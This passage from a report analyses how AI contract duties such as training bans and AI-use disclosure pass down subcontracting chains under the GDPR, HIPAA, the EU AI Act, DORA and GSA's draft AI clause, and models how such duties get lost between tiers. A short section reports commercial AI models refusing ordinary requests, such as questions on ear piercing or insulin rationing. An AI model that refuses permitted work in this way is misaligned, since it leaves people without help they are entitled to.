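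Paragraph 10 of Article 28 matters most for model training. A processor that breaks the regulation by deciding for itself what to use the data for becomes a controller for that use. A developer that trains its own model on the claimants' recordings has chosen its own purpose, so it needs its own legal basis and is responsible to the claimants. This applies even if its contract with the vendor allowed the training and it promised the agency nothing. Training isn't completely banned, because the developer may argue that it has a legal basis, and the GDPR doesn't apply to text that is truly anonymous.

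The Danish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, how far down the chain a controller has to look. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (October 2024) that the controller has to look all the way down. Controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk, and the processor should supply it without waiting for a request. The EDPB (2024) defines identity as a name, an address, a contact person and a description of the processing.

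The EDPB was much less strict about checking the contracts. According to its own summary, a controller has no duty to ask systematically for the contracts further down the chain to check that they include the obligations. The controller decides case by case whether it needs a copy to prove its own compliance. It can rely on what its processor tells it, but should check more closely when the processing is high-risk. The Danish agency could therefore have a complete and accurate list of companies even if the vendor's contract with the developer contained no limit on training. The opinion doesn't bind courts, though national regulators are likely to follow it.

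The people interviewed can use the list too, because they have a right to ask who received their data. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that the answer must normally name the actual recipients. A claimant could ask the agency who received a recording, and the agency would have to find the developer's name. None of the American terms in the study gives claimants a similar right.

The controller learns about AI use mostly as a by-product of the subprocessor list. A list that names a well-known model developer beside the words "speech to text" makes the use of AI obvious. But if the vendor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, no new company processes the data, so Article 28(2) requires no notice. The vendor could replace its human typists with a model and the agency's list would stay the same. The agency can close that gap by specifying the method of transcription in its instructions,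 because a processor may process personal data only on the controller's documented instructions.

If the freelancer works independently, they would need authorisation as a sub-processor, and pasting interview notes into a personal chatbot almost certainly goes beyond any instructions. Under paragraph 10, they could become a controller for what they did and be personally liable to the claimants. The regulator could also pursue the chatbot company, but the company would not be on the agency's list because only the freelancer could have added it.

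### Health data under HIPAA

HIPAA originally bound "covered entities", mainly hospitals, doctors and health insurers, which then bound their suppliers by contract. Congress changed this in 2009, and the health department carried out the change in a 2013 rule. Business associates (suppliers that handle protected health information for a covered entity) and their subcontractors became directly liable for breaking HIPAA's security rule and parts of its privacy and breach-notice rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors* (2013) explained.

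Jones Day's *HHS Releases Guidance on Direct Liability for Business Associates Under HIPAA* (2019) notes that a company counts as a business associate because of its role, even if it has no agreement with the covered entity. Each company must still sign an agreement with the one below it. But if the analytics company skipped this step, the vendor would still owe the legal duties, whereas a flow-down clause can't bind a vendor that hasn't agreed to it.

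Suppose the benefit were Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The agency that runs it is a covered entity, so the companies that handle its interviews, including the transcription vendor and the model developer, would be business associates. The developer may not know that the audio is health information. In guidance on a similar problem, the health department says cloud companies can have a defence if they didn't know what they were storing and corrected any non-compliance within 30 days of finding out.

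Direct liability covers only a fixed list of duties. Mondaq's *OCR Reminds Business Associates of Direct Liability for Noncompliance with HIPAA Rules* lists some of them, including impermissible use of health information and failure to report a breach to the company above within 60 days. If the developer and the three companies above it each took the full 60 days, the agency could hear of the breach only after 240 days, although the rule also forbids unreasonable delay. Haynes Boone's *OCR Issues Fact Sheet on Direct Liability for Business Associates Under HIPAA* notes that the covered entity must tell the patients even when a subcontractor caused the breach. Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself, so only the health department and state attorneys general can enforce it.

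HIPAA does not require companies to disclose their use of AI, so a subcontractor with the right agreements in place can replace a typist with an AI model without reporting the change. The law limits training indirectly, because a business associate may use health information only as its agreement and the rules permit. That limit no longer applies once the data is de-identified, so a vendor whose agreement lets it de-identify the data can then train on it.

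An independent freelancer would probably count as a subcontractor and be personally liable for the impermissible disclosure. It is less clear whether the chatbot company would be a business associate. It received the notes through a consumer account, so it is hard to say it held them on behalf of anyone but the freelancer.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 25(4) of the AI Act deals specifically with AI, but it covers a small part of the chain. The provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

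The benefits study is outside this rule because a consultants' report is not an AI system. Suppose instead that the Danish agency bought a system to assess who qualifies for a benefit, a use on the Act's high-risk list, and that the system used the vendor's software to transcribe interviews. The vendor would have to sign an agreement with the system's provider. The developer's model would also be part of the system, so on a broad reading the provider would need an agreement with the developer too, even though the two have never dealt with each other. On a narrower reading, the vendor's agreement is enough, and the article's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

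Either way, the information goes to the system's provider to help it comply. The agency isn't a party to the agreement and gets no right to see it. Enforcement also looks weak, because the Act's list of fines for specific breaches, as adopted in 2024, doesn't include Article 25. Any penalty for an uncooperative supplier would have to come from national rules.

The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it and the rest of the high-risk rules in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that law took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. For listed uses such as benefits decisions, the new date is December 2, 2027, as Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026) reported when negotiators reached the deal in May. For AI built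 into certain regulated products, such as toys, the article applies from August 2028. A three-year supply contract signed today would still be running in December 2027, so a provider that leaves the clause out now may have to reopen the contract.

Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build those models into their own AI systems. The developer in the example may therefore owe the vendor documents about its model. But the vendor already knows that it uses the model, and the Act doesn't require the vendor to pass the documents up to the analytics company.

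The Act's labelling rules come closer to a general duty to reveal AI. Companies whose systems generate synthetic text, audio or images must mark the output in a machine-readable way, although the amendments gave systems already on the market extra time, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A transcript may fall outside this rule, which exempts tools that don't substantially alter the user's input. The rule would fit the freelancer's chatbot summary better, but a hidden mark is unlikely to survive once the freelancer copies the text into a document and edits it, and nobody in the chain has a duty to look for one.

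### IT services for banks under DORA

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, mostly reaches the lower tiers through the bank's own contracts. A bank must keep a register of its IT suppliers, and its contracts must specify whether the supplier may subcontract services that support a "critical or important function", such as payments. Under a detailed 2025 rule, a supplier that subcontracts those services remains responsible for its subcontractors, must warn the bank of material changes early enough for it to object, and must ensure that subcontractors give the bank and its supervisors the same access and audit rights as the supplier does.

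That last condition resembles the third-party beneficiary route, with a regulator checking that the bank has put it in the contract. Supervisors can act directly against an IT company only if they have designated it as critical to the financial sector. That power suits large cloud companies and would almost certainly not cover a transcription start-up.

The financial supervisors who drafted the 2025 rule wanted banks to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors for critical functions. The European Commission rejected the draft in January 2025, saying this went beyond what DORA allowed, and the final rule omits the requirement. In October 2024, the EDPB had concluded that controllers must be able to name every processor in the chain, even for low-risk work.

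If a bank had ordered the interview study to find out why customers close their accounts, the stricter conditions would not apply, because a bank can operate without such a study. The vendor might appear in the supplier's own records but probably not in the bank's register, and the freelancer would hardly count as an IT supplier. When a service supports a critical function, DORA requires the bank to know about the subcontracting, whether the subcontractor runs an AI model or a database.

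## Can a contractor impose terms on the company that made the AI model?

A transcription vendor with eight employees can rarely get a large model developer to change its contract. But the consulting firm that sells the agency a call-centre assistant may ask the vendor to promise that the developer won't train on claimants' calls and will delete them when the contract ends. The vendor can safely promise this only if the developer has already promised it the same thing.

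Contractors call this the flow-up problem. Formally, the terms pass down the chain to the developer, the company furthest from the agency. But the developer has the most bargaining power in the chain and barely needs the business of the vendor trying to impose those terms.

### What the small vendor has to promise

Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, called this a "David and Goliath problem". Her example is a company that sells a document-analysis tool built on Anthropic's Claude and adds little more than an interface. Under GSA's March draft, that company would be responsible for Anthropic's compliance, even though Anthropic's only link to the government contract might be an ordinary API agreement.

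The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, explained in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft left much of this in place. The draft required contractors to give the agency 30 days' warning of any planned material change to the model, but a contractor may first hear of a change when the developer publishes release notes. Contractors also had to certify whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, information that developers typically don't share with customers.

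Another duty was to keep people from reading government data during normal operations. The Coalition objected that contractors can't stop a commercial provider from reviewing content by hand. In the call centre, if a developer's software flags disturbing material for a person to check, it will probably flag calls in which claimants talk about suicide or violence, which the agency would least want a stranger to read.

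The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, wrote that prime contractors can push a small supplier to accept the government's terms if it wants to keep selling to them, while the supplier lacks the economic power to make a commercial AI platform accept the same terms. The association's typical member has fewer than ten developers and no in-house lawyer. Paying an outside lawyer to review the flow-down clauses once can use up a meaningful share of its profit on the contract.

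Large companies also objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's AI behaves. Palantir has far more leverage than an eight-person vendor, so small size can't fully explain why contractors struggle to impose terms on model developers. Even a large customer normally has to rely on what the developer says about how data is handled on the developer's servers.

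### The software industry's argument

In July 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for business software companies, sent GSA comments on the June draft. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) argues in detail against passing contract terms down to developers.

BSA starts from privity, noting that developers are typically not parties to the government contract and often have no relationship with it. The same is true of the company that cleans up the audio files or hosts the backups, and flow-down clauses exist to deal with that lack of privity.

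When a prime contractor hires a subcontractor for a government job, the subcontractor must accept the government's terms to get the work. A vendor's agreement with its model developer usually covers all of the vendor's customers and may be years older than the agency's contract, so the vendor has no job to offer the developer in exchange for accepting those terms.

This explains why a developer won't negotiate separately for each government contract, but a developer can still accept outside terms. Under the GDPR, a developer that processes personal data for European businesses has to accept the data protection terms in Article 28, and it can use one standard agreement for every customer. Developers have a strong reason to agree, since a European business can't lawfully use a processor without those terms. GSA has less leverage. Tillipman doubted that leading AI companies would accept the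 March terms when federal contracts bring in only a small part of their commercial revenue.

BSA's third premise is that contractors have no bargaining power over developers. BSA adds that the same problem can arise with any company in the chain that has no direct contract with the contractor. BSA is mostly right that contractors can't change a developer's terms, but a vendor can switch developers. If one developer's terms allow training on customers' audio, the vendor can look for another whose terms don't. Switching costs money because the vendor has to test the new model's transcripts, which may be worse. But BSA treats the model as already chosen before the contractor gets involved.

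When a contractor uses a model that anyone can download, there may be nobody to sign its terms. BSA says that open-source developers, if they are active and contactable at all, will not agree to government-specific terms "under any circumstances". The Association for Competitive Technology adds that companies take such software under "as-is" licences, which typically disclaim responsibility for how others use it. PSC, a trade group for companies that sell services to the government, also called the flow-down duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026).

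This question is the hardest to answer, but it matters least for protecting the calls, because the publisher of a model that the vendor runs on its own servers has no recordings to delete. The agency might still want to know who built the model and what data it was trained on, but contract terms can't make a publisher disclose this if it hasn't agreed to them.

### What BSA asked for instead

BSA wanted GSA to drop the mandatory role-based flow-downs and require only disclosure of the models that the customer uses directly. The government could then decide whether to use them.

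BSA's members include model developers such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, along with many companies that build other firms' models into their products. Both groups would gain from this proposal, because the developers would avoid government terms and the other companies would avoid answering for the developers.

In the same comments, BSA also asked GSA to apply the clause only to model developers, leaving out companies that build a model into other software unless they make a custom system for the government. If the consulting firm's call-centre assistant is a standard product sold to many clients, the clause would not cover the firm or the vendor, because they only build on someone else's model. It would not cover the developer either, because nobody would have to pass the clause on. With both changes, the clause would mainly cover developers that sell directly to the government and companies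 that build custom systems for it.

BSA also wanted to limit the disclosure to models "primarily responsible" for the contract's outputs and to exempt products that already have a federal security authorisation. The consulting firm would probably have to name the model that drafts replies, because caseworkers in the call centre would read them. But it could argue that the transcription model is a background component, even though that model processes the callers' speech.

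### A hollow clause or an overloaded vendor

Tillipman thought GSA was right to look past the company that signs the contract. A clause that binds only that company accomplishes little when much of the risk lies with companies further down the chain. But the March draft made the prime contractor responsible for binding those companies, and the prime may be the smallest company involved.

She also pointed to the False Claims Act, a US law that allows triple damages for false claims to the government and lets whistleblowers bring cases. A prime contractor takes a serious risk if it certifies a developer's conduct without a practical way to check it, and a whistleblower would find the prime easier to sue than the developer.

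BSA cited the same difficulty as a reason to remove duties. Tillipman wanted to keep meaningful disclosure, incident reporting, the government's right to test what it buys, and limits on data use. She thought agencies should build the expertise to enforce such terms instead of relying on one overloaded clause.

Strict terms may also change who sells to the government. Tillipman expected mid-sized and smaller AI companies to bear most of the burden, while large ones with government sales divisions could absorb the terms or negotiate around them. The Association for Competitive Technology feared higher prices and fewer specialised suppliers. Neither mentions that losing small suppliers could simplify data handling, since nobody would need to pass terms on if the agency bought its call-centre assistant directly from the developer.

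### Which proposals GSA adopted

GSA adopted much of Nvidia's idea that duties should apply to whoever receives the data. Nvidia had argued that the June draft put duties on publishers of open models who might never receive government data, and the final clause no longer does. Nvidia sells chips and benefits when more companies run their own models, but its argument is sound for data handling.

The change largely solves the missing-counterparty problem but does almost nothing about the bargaining problem, because the vendor still needs the agreement of any developer whose API receives the calls.

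Duties about the model itself fit the data principle less well. The publisher's choices determine how often a downloaded model mishears a claimant with a strong accent. The agency can test for that fault, but it can't use the clause to make the publisher fix it.

The final clause keeps attestation, but gives industry less than it wanted. Under the June draft, as the Coalition quotes it, a contractor could show due diligence either by flowing the terms down or by getting an attestation from each company. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* summarizes the final clause with "and" in place of "or". If contractors must therefore do both, a vendor whose developer refuses to sign is worse off than under the June draft. The "best efforts" standard doesn't obviously help, since it applies to choosing and overseeing subcontractors, while the flow-down itself is mandatory.

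The industry groups disagreed about whether attestations work. The Coalition said major developers don't issue them to individual customers. BSA, whose members include some of those developers, called attestation an "otherwise workable compliance mechanism" and asked GSA for a standard template. A template could meet the Coalition's objection if a developer could sign it once for every contractor to use.

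BSA also asked GSA to protect any contractor that reasonably relied on a developer's documents without actual knowledge of a violation. Acceptable documents would include published terms of service and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, such as those for security. It seems fair that the contractor would no longer be liable for misconduct it couldn't detect, but an "actual knowledge" test also gives contractors a reason not to ask questions. A contractor that read the developer's terms in January and missed a change in March might still be protected, and a good security audit wouldn't necessarily reveal that the developer trains on customers' audio.

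The Coalition proposed protecting contractors when a developer refuses to cooperate despite their commercially reasonable efforts. Under that rule, the vendor could ask for a training ban, be refused, and send the calls to the developer anyway. The Coalition didn't propose requiring the vendor to tell the agency about the refusal, which would at least let the agency stop the work.

GSA did roughly the opposite of what BSA suggested on disclosure. It kept the mandatory flow-down and apparently dropped the general duty to list models. The agency therefore has to rely on terms that a developer may refuse, without a list it could use to identify which developer to ask about.

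The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate with the major developers itself and publish a list of those whose terms it accepts. The buyer with the most leverage would then do the bargaining, and the eight-person vendor would only have to choose from the list. Even GSA might not get everything it wanted, for the reason Tillipman gave about revenue. Neither Wiley's nor Will's account of the final clause mentions such a list.

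### The Pentagon's limit on commercial subcontracts

Section 1824 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 added 10 U.S.C. 3459. According to BSA, this provision bars the Secretary of Defense from requiring a clause in a subcontract for commercial products or services unless the clause is on a list in the department's purchasing regulation. The limit takes effect only when the department publishes the list, which it had not done when BSA wrote in July 2026.

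The provision doesn't bind GSA, but defence agencies buy a great deal through GSA's contracts. BSA argued that once the list is published, a defence officer ordering under a GSA contract couldn't require the flow-down to a developer unless the list included the AI clause. Civilian agencies ordering under the same contract still could. A vendor would then need two sets of terms for one developer, depending on which agency ordered.

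Senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd cited section 1824 in a letter to GSA's administrator on June 11. They objected that the clause made prime contractors liable for AI subcontractors with no direct relationship to a federal agency.

BSA's reading may be right, but it is open to dispute. GSA wrote the AI clause, so the government could argue that the Defense Department isn't the one requiring it. The department could also avoid the conflict by putting the clause on its list. GSA's final text still has a mandatory flow-down to companies that handle the data, so the October rewording didn't remove the issue.

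According to BSA, the law limits which clauses the department can require in a commercial subcontract, but not what the prime owes the department. If a defence agency bought the call-centre assistant, it could lose the power to make the consulting firm pass the training ban on to the developer and still hold the firm to that ban. The firm would then carry the risk that Tillipman described, and would have even less to show the developer when asking it to sign.

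### What standard terms already offer

A vendor that can't negotiate gets the developer's standard terms, which may be better than one would expect from the argument over flow-down. Tillipman wrote in March that most major AI providers already accept some limit on reusing a customer's inputs and outputs, and that many promise not to train on them.

The agency's other wishes match standard practice less well. The table compares what the agency would want for the call-centre assistant with what Tillipman, BSA and the Coalition say about commercial practice. Developers' terms differ, so the vendor would need to read its own agreement.

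| What the agency would want | What commercial practice tends to offer | What the agency may not get |
|---|---|---|
| No training on calls or draft replies | A promise not to train on inputs and outputs | The same promise for usage logs and data derived from them |
| Deletion when the contract ends | Deletion on the developer's normal schedule | Immediate deletion of backups and security logs |
| Nobody at the developer reads the calls | Possible human review of content | A guarantee that no employee sees a call |
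| Names of the developer's own suppliers | Routine use of sub-processors, named for customers where data protection law requires it | A notice addressed to the agency |
| Warning before the model changes | Release notes | Advance notice of every material change |
| An account of how the developer built the model | Published documentation and security reports | Training data and internal testing methods |

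Both sides have a case on retention. The Coalition points out that cloud systems keep backups on fixed cycles and that a court case can oblige a company to preserve data. BSA says that federal security rules require providers to keep some usage logs, which may contain what users typed. A clause requiring total deletion could therefore be impossible for any large developer to sign honestly. The agency would do better to set a fixed maximum retention period and ban the use of retained copies for anything else.

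The agency should watch the promise about training most closely, because developers make it as a commercial choice. BSA asked GSA to let contractors use inputs and outputs to improve their services, provided the use either benefited only the government or didn't identify the government or reveal its confidential information. A recording with the names removed could meet the second condition and still contain a claimant's account of losing a child. BSA also said that companies can't feasibly isolate or remove data once it has gone into a trained model. If that is right, a duty to delete data when the contract ends comes too late for any call that a developer has already trained on.

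These commitments protect the account holder. If the developer weakens its terms, it will tell the vendor, who may not remember which government contracts relied on the old version. The freelancer in the benefits study has a personal account, so the developer's business terms don't cover the notes.

### Terms that come from the developer

Developers can impose rules on everyone else in the chain much more easily than a contractor can impose terms on them. A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and the developer can require a vendor to hold its own customers to the same policy. The consulting firm and the agency accept that policy, knowingly or not, as a condition of using the product.

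A developer can enforce these rules without a contract with the agency, because its software can refuse a request. Tillipman once asked ChatGPT whether a needle or a device was better for piercing children's ears, and it wouldn't answer. In the call centre, a claimant might ask whether it is safe to ration insulin until a payment arrives, and the assistant might refuse to draft a reply. The consulting firm might have no setting to turn off these refusals.

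GSA's March draft tried to stop such refusals when they came from a company's discretionary policies, but explicitly did not require anyone to retrain a model. Tillipman saw two problems. First, it is hard to tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from filters around it. Second, many refusals exist because the developer doesn't trust the model's answers on medicine or law, so removing those refusals could make the assistant less accurate, which the same draft forbade.

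The Pentagon has pushed harder against developers' policies. Its January 2026 AI strategy called for models available for "any lawful use", according to Tillipman. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached a federal court, where the Association for Competitive Technology filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In its comments to GSA, the association cited the dispute as a reason to fear that officials would end contracts arbitrarily.

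A developer can also close an account. GSA's June draft gave the government an "irrevocable" licence for the length of the work, and BSA objected that a contractor using someone else's model can't guarantee that the developer won't end the contractor's own licence. If the developer cut off the vendor for breaking its usage policy, the call-centre assistant would stop working, whatever the consulting firm had promised the agency.

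The Association for Competitive Technology asked GSA to give contractors limited, secure access to government data so that they could check that agencies stay within the scope of their licences. For the call centre, a company could then look through claimants' calls to check whether the agency was using the software as agreed.

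## How much of a duty is lost at each tier?

When a model developer refuses a contract term, the vendor that asked for it at least knows. Duties usually drop out of a chain less noticeably, through an old template, a badly worded form or a software update, and every company involved may believe it has complied.

### Five ways to lose a duty

The simplest way to lose the agency's two terms for the benefits study, the training ban and the duty to report AI use, is to leave them out of a subcontract. The consulting firm sends the analytics company its usual subcontract, which its lawyers last revised in 2021. It has a decent confidentiality clause but nothing about AI, so neither duty passes to the analytics company.

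A company can also copy the clause but narrow what "AI" means. GSA's March draft borrowed a broad statutory definition that covers any software that works even partly by machine learning. According to an alert on JD Supra, though, it leaves out common commercial products with embedded AI, much as the OMB memo does. The June draft, according to Crowell & Moring, exempted language models whose functions were "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured". A lawyer at the consulting firm who wants official wording might copy the June exemption into the subcontract. The analytics company could then truthfully report no AI, since transcription is arguably incidental to a contract for interviews.

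A company may also pass the clause to its subcontractors but not to its transcription vendor, because it doesn't count the vendor as a subcontractor. The Defense Department's *204.1701 Definitions* excludes overhead suppliers only for an inventory of service contracts, where the exclusion does little harm. A purchasing department that applied the same rule to AI terms would miss the transcription vendor. GSA's March draft avoided this problem with its Service Provider category, but few purchasing systems sort suppliers that way, so someone would still have to check card payments to find these vendors.

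Sometimes a disclosure clause reaches a subcontractor, but the subcontractor's answer doesn't get back up the chain. The vendor names its model developer on a form, and a project manager at the analytics company files it. Three weeks later, the consulting firm asks the analytics company whether it uses AI. The project manager thinks only of the company's own staff and answers no.

Finally, a tool can gain an AI feature after everyone has signed. Suppose the vendor used human typists when the study began and switched to an AI model in the eighth month. Nobody signs a new contract, so nobody has an occasion to ask about the change, and the list the agency received at the start is now out of date.

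### A simple model of the loss

If each hand-off from one company to the next preserves the duty with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* hand-offs preserve it with probability *pⁿ*. The benefits study has three hand-offs between the consulting firm and the model developer, so if *p* is 0.9, the duty reaches the developer with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

A disclosure duty also requires an answer to come back up the chain. For the agency to learn which model the vendor uses, the clause has to get through two hand-offs down to the vendor, and the answer has to get through three steps back up to the agency. If each step has a 0.9 chance of success, the agency gets the answer 59% of the time. The training ban only has to get down the chain, so the same companies, taking the same care, will deliver the ban more often than the disclosure. Incident notice can also arrive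 late even when every company passes it on, as with the four 72-hour notices that together took twelve days.

In a larger contract, a prime contractor might have five subcontractors with five suppliers each. The clause must then be handed down 30 times, five times by the prime and 25 times by the subcontractors. If each hand-off works with probability 0.95, about 90% of the second-tier suppliers receive the clause, but the chance that all 30 hand-offs work is only about 21%. A prime contractor could correctly report 90% coverage even though an auditor would find a gap in nearly four out of five such contracts. For a 90% chance of a complete chain, only about one hand-off in 285 could fail.

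The figure that matters depends on the duty. An agency compiling an inventory of AI systems can tolerate two or three missing suppliers out of 25 and follow up with them later. But one supplier without the clause may be enough to defeat a training ban, because a developer can't easily remove the recordings from a trained model.

The model gives every hand-off the same reliability, *p*, which is certainly wrong at the bottom of the chain. If a developer won't accept the term, *p* for that step is zero, however careful everyone above has been. The model also treats a duty as either intact or lost, although a narrower definition leaves part of it in force. Finally, it doesn't allow for a lost duty reappearing lower down, as a training ban can when the vendor's standard terms with its developer already contain one. Disclosure duties seldom reappear this way, because standard terms rarely require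 anyone to inform a customer's customer.

Some suppliers also matter more than others, and those without the clause may be the ones most likely to need it, such as a freelancer whom the analytics company hired in a hurry. If that freelancer holds the notes of every interview, a clause that covers 90% of suppliers could cover much less than 90% of the data.

The model also leaves out time. Suppose one in ten of the suppliers not yet using AI starts using it each year without telling anyone. After three years, only 73% of the suppliers that truthfully answered "no AI" at signing would still be free of it. Asking suppliers again every year would help with this, but better flow-down at signing would not.

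### When the losses come together

The assumption of independence fails when several hand-offs depend on one decision, as they often do in practice. A company normally has one subcontract template, so if the consulting firm's template contains the AI clause, all five of its subcontractors receive it, and otherwise none do. If each company that passes work down uses one template, the 30 hand-offs depend on six decisions, one by the prime and one by each subcontractor.

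| Reliability of each decision | Second-tier suppliers that receive the clause | Average number missed, out of 25 | Chance of no gap, with a separate decision for every contract | Chance of no gap, with one template per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81% | 4.8 | 4% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 2.4 | 21% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.5 | 74% | 94% |

Templates don't change average coverage, but they cluster the gaps, so more chains have no gaps and a few have many. If the prime required its own template at every tier, a reliability of 0.95 would mean a 95% chance that every contract in the chain had the clause and a 5% chance that none did. That is probably a good trade for the agency, which could check the entire chain by reading one document, but a bad definition in that document would appear in all 30 contracts.

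A shared supplier has the same effect. If 20 of the 25 second-tier suppliers send their work to one developer, a single change to that developer's terms could undo the training ban for all 20 on the same day.

### How licence terms survive the way down

We can't determine *p* from any of this. Subcontracts are private, and there seems to be no published count of how often AI clauses reach the second or third tier. The defence industry's security clauses are probably the closest comparison, but researchers can observe each link in open-source AI supply chains. Developers publish datasets and models on Hugging Face, other developers build programs with them and publish the code on GitHub, and each item usually has a licence that anyone can read.

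Many copyright licences work rather like flow-down clauses. Some require the next user to pass on restrictions on use, and even the most permissive usually require that user to keep the author's notice. One legal advantage over a subcontract is that a copyright owner can often enforce the conditions against someone the owner has never dealt with, so lack of privity shouldn't be the reason these duties disappear.

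Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected details of 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models. They searched GitHub for code that loaded any of 9,112 popular models, excluding code that only mentioned a model in a comment, and found 136,375 repositories. They then applied a set of rules to decide whether each licence was compatible with the one before it.

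Licence conflicts appeared in 17.5% of links from a dataset to a model and in 35.5% of links from a model to an application (128,568 of 362,424). In most conflicts at the second step, the model had a licence written for AI, typically one that restricts how people may use the model, and the application had a permissive licence, which allowed almost any use. Only 0.4% of links from models with such AI licences led to an application with a licence of the same kind.

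The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. For the same step, the conflict rate was 1.1% under a table from earlier research and 3.2% under the European Commission's table. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these older tables miss terms specific to AI licences, which is plausible, and that a cautious lawyer would find even more conflicts than they did. But they counted a program as using a model if its code loads the model, and a program that downloads a model when it runs may never distribute a copy. Whether its author must then repeat the model's terms depends on the licence. I would treat 35.5% as a measure of how often the terms stop being visible, rather than how often someone broke them.

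The study also shows why the simple model can mislead. If one duty were lost independently at each of the two steps, about 47% of chains would have a conflict somewhere, but the researchers found conflicts in 25% when they compared datasets directly with applications. Much of the loss at the second step involves terms that the model's developer added, which were never in the dataset's licence. The same happens in AI subcontracting, where a developer's usage policy enters at the bottom of the chain and has to be passed up to the agency.

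Most of these conflicts were avoidable. For 86.4% of those between models and applications, the researchers' software could suggest a licence that satisfied every upstream term. This suggests that the conflicts came more from habit and inattention than from terms that were impossible to meet, and a prime contractor can fix inattention with a better template.

### Losses that run in one direction

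In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each model to the parent it was adapted from. The child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. If that rate applied independently at each generation, about 61% of great-grandchildren would still have the original licence.

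A new licence can be stricter than the old one, but 84% of the changes fitted a single ordering of licences, which runs roughly from company licences, such as Google's for its Gemma models, to more open ones. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences without Gemma's restrictions on use. Random carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions, so many developers seem to either prefer lighter terms or accept a lighter default.

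A subcontractor also has an incentive to narrow the definition of AI, because it then has less to report, and a lawyer who simplifies a clause will seldom make it broader. So *p* depends partly on what companies stand to gain when a duty is lost, and more training for purchasing staff won't change that incentive.

Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptive data attached to related models. On average, the data for two models adapted from the same parent were more alike than the data for either model and the parent. Independent errors by each developer would have produced the opposite pattern. One likely cause is shared software. About 30% of adapted models had descriptions containing the phrase "automatically generated" or its reverse, which the researchers think comes from the tools people use to adapt models. Like a subcontract template, these tools repeat the same omissions across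 thousands of models.

A child's model card, the page that describes the model and its limits, was also about half as long as its parent's on average. Even when a disclosure is passed on, it can lose most of its detail. For example, "speech model X, version 3, with recordings deleted after 30 days" might reach the agency as "uses AI tools".

People who adapt open models often do so unpaid, with no customer and no signed contract. A consulting firm that could lose a government contract has more reason to be careful, so 15% per step is probably too pessimistic for a first-tier hand-off, though it may be about right for a freelancer.

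### Terms that were missing from the start

A company lower in the chain can copy a clause only if it received the whole text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by much of the same team, reports that many developers never publish that text. The audit traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, concentrating on permissive licences, which require very little beyond keeping the licence text and the copyright notice.

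Of those with permissive labels, 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models lacked the full licence text. One popular language model, on which 907 applications in the sample depended, had a permissive label but no licence text, so the applications' developers couldn't have copied the text from the model's files. The equivalent in a subcontract is a clause saying "supplier shall comply with the customer's AI requirements" without the requirements attached.

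The researchers found that models kept the notice in 16 of 58 links from datasets with complete notices (27.6%), and applications kept it in 121 of 2,104 links from models with complete notices (5.75%). Their software looked for the exact wording of the notice, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it counted an application that credited the model in its own words as a loss. That test is too strict for a disclosure duty, because an agency would accept a paraphrase that named the right model.

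In 27 applications, both the dataset and the model upstream had complete notices, and 12 of these applications (44%) kept both. Hardly any would have done so if every application had dropped notices at the average rate. The sample is small, and in some cases one organisation may have published the whole chain, but the result suggests that careful companies tend to build on each other's work. In subcontracting, an average *p* would then combine a minority of chains that keep nearly everything with a majority that lose almost everything.

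Where the terms are stored also seems to matter. On GitHub, where developers usually put the licence in its own file, 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications had complete documents of their own. On Hugging Face, where the licence is mostly a label on a description page, the figures were 2.3% for datasets and 3.2% for models. Jewitt and colleagues think the design of the two sites explains much of the difference. If so, a purchasing system that blocks subcontracts without an attached AI schedule might do more to preserve these duties than a better-written clause.

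The audit could include only models whose developers had named their training data, which was 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. The researchers decline to guess whether the other chains would look better or worse. That 7.1% is the closest either licence study comes to measuring disclosure, but Hugging Face doesn't require disclosure, so the figure doesn't show how many suppliers would answer if a contract required them to.

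### What happens to answers on the way back up

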